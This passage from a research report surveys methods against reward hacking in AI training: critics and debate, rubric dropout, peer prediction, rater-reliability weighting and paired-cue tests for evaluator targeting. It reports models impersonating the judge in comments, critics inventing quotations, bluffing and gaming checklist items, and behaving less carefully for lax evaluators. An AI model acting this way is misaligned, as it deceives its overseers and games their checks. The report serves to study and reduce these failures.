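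Without a critic, the judge became steadily worse during training at telling right answers from wrong ones. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge's performance remained stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and didn't fall afterwards. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward depended on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

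The judge was equally weak in both versions, so the result suggests that the incentive depends on what a judge fails to notice rather than on a fixed level of gullibility. When the researchers weakened the judge further by limiting its reasoning, the solver exploited it sooner. Letting the solver answer the criticism brought accuracy back close to that of the normal judge with a single criticism.

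Debate also gives the critic a reason to deceive the same judge. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic rarely did so late in training. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Debate training also needed more steps, partly because only about half of each batch trained the solver.

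The same researchers also had the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one. Comparisons remove the effect of leniency, but the model learned to exploit this judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

### Dropping grading criteria at random

A model can also exploit a checklist whose items never change, for example by opening every answer with a neat summary to satisfy "well-organised". In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30–50% of the checklist at each training step. All answers to the same question were scored on the same remaining items, so their rewards stayed comparable. The judge still marked the whole list in one go, and the method required no extra judging.

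The experiments used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger judge, at about 20 times the price, regularly graded the models' answers to new questions. For the largest model, dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Peak scores were much the same with and without dropout, so the benefit came from a slower decline. On science questions, the largest model still fell about 16 points from its peak with dropout, compared with about 22 points without it.

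Similar checklist items have to be dropped together. If three items state the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement half the time, which improved the results further. Giving more weight to the items on which answers differed most produced worse results than leaving the checklist unchanged. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this weighting increased the pressure on exactly the items the model was learning to game.

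A developer could apply the same idea to raters by leaving out a random few at each step. But this wouldn't change the average reward for a flaw such as bluffing, so if the whole pool rewards bluffing on average, random parts of it will too. The method probably works because shortcuts that depend on a single item are rewarded less consistently, so it might slow the exploitation of one credulous rater without removing the incentive.

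### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Another approach avoids asking an evaluator whether an answer is good. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction, in which several models answer the same question and a separate "expert" model estimates what one of them will say, before and after reading another's answer. The author of the answer it read receives

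log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

If reading an answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, the answer scores log 4, or about 1.4. A misleading answer that lowers the estimate to 5% scores about -0.7. The expert can be weak because it only has to make predictions. In one experiment, an expert with 135 million parameters supplied the reward for an 8-billion-parameter model that had earlier been trained to deceive, and the larger model recovered most of its lost truthfulness.

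One of the paper's theorems shows that when participants and experts hold different background beliefs, honesty is still approximately the best strategy if the pool is large and representative, so lies tailored to particular individuals no longer bring an advantage. The guarantee assumes that the other participants are honest. A group of models with the same false belief, or the same habit of lying, could still help the expert predict one another's answers.

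### Estimating each rater's reliability

If the developer knew how reliable each rater was, it could best combine the verdicts of A, B and C by weighting each verdict by how much more common it is for sound outputs than for flawed ones. B's approval is weak evidence that an output is sound, because B approves most outputs. B's rejection is more informative than A's or C's, because it is four times as common for flawed outputs as for sound ones, compared with 2.2 times for A's and 1.3 times for C's. With equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs, the most accurate rule is to approve whenever both A and B do, and ignore C. This rule passes 19% of flawed outputs and 62% of sound ones, and is right 72% of the time, compared with 69% for the majority vote.

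Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating how much weight to give each rater when the right answers aren't known. It starts with a guess at the right verdicts, such as the majority's, and uses these to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the verdicts, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

The method tends to fail when raters share their mistakes, because raters who are wrong together appear to confirm one another. On Kohli's main question set, it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers reached only 72.2%. Across four sets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

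Newer methods account for raters' reliability during training. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, some treat a rater's reliability as varying with the type of prompt, and others choose which rater to ask about each comparison. Sending difficult questions to experts should improve the labels. But it also makes a question's topic a stronger cue to who will judge it, so a model could learn to be less careful on topics that don't go to experts.

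User feedback is harder to correct because a private conversation usually has only one rating. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a general method for data with one judgment per comparison. The method gives full weight to judgments that the model being trained agrees with, and adjusts only those it disagrees with. It worked well in tests where 10–30% of the labels had been flipped. But it could backfire if the model had already learned to prefer bluffs, because the adjusted judgments would then include those of careful users.

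### When a dissenter isn't mistaken

The main objection to weighting is that it can treat raters' unusual values as errors. For example, *RA-DPO* (2026), a method for training models to recognise sexism, uses the majority's label as the preferred answer and the opposite label as the rejected one. One version includes an example twice if at least five-sixths of the raters agreed. Suppose five of six raters see nothing wrong with a remark, and the sixth recognises an insult that people like her often hear. That version would include the remark twice, each time training the model to reject her label.

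*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) treats such cases more gently by giving less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagree. The model still doesn't learn the dissenter's view, but it also learns less from the majority's. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose of the ratings. Liu and colleagues ask whether a reward model should estimate the average person's preferences, those of particular groups, those of each individual, or some compromise among them, and measuring raters' reliability cannot settle that question.

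The objection is much weaker for factual errors. A developer could measure reliability only on outputs known to be sound or to contain planted errors, and use the resulting weights only for claims of the same kind. Someone who misses invented citations would then have less influence on judgments about whether citations are real, but as much as anyone else on whether a joke is offensive. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly suggests separating real disagreement from unreliable answers. Its proposed remedies include removing questions whose wording heavily affects the answers. Raters could otherwise be marked as unreliable because of a flaw in the question.

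### Changing only the cue

A developer can test whether any of these schemes reduces targeting by sending a model the same request twice and changing only the cue about the evaluator. As in the two-evaluator test proposed earlier, the request could come from a colleague who wants a bug fixed, and who says in one version that they ran the last program and in the other that they forwarded it without reading it.

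Suppose that in 1,000 such pairs the model bluffs under both cues in 150 of them, only with the careless colleague in 60, and only with the careful one in 20. Its average bluffing rate, 19%, measures how deceptive it is overall. The difference between the cues, four percentage points (95% interval about 2.3 to 5.7), measures targeting. A scheme could lower one of these numbers without lowering the other. Hiding evaluators' identities during training should reduce the difference, while rechecks that don't depend on the evaluator should reduce the average.

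Rentschler and Roberts used the same principle to detect a different kind of cheating. During training, they gave a model the right answer along with each question. In the test, they replaced it with a random answer from another question. Models rewarded only for being correct often justified the wrong answer. A model rewarded for reasoning that led logically from the question to an answer ignored the wrong answer more often, and got over 80% of the questions right.

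Testing for targeting is difficult because the developer has to know which cue to change, and a model can learn one as arbitrary as a favourite colour. A developer could start by training a simple program to predict, from the prompt alone, which flawed answers evaluators had approved. If it predicted better than chance, the developer could first swap the words it relied on. Otherwise, either the prompts contained little that a model could have used or the program was too simple to find it.

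As with the tests proposed earlier, the developer should run this one before and after training, and also change an unrelated detail for comparison. The strongest evidence would come from training copies of one model under different rating schemes, with the same minority of credulous evaluators in each, and comparing how far the two numbers moved. The experiments with judge panels, rechecks, debate and dropout didn't include such a minority, so they show how to reduce pooled exploitation but didn't measure the effect on targeting.
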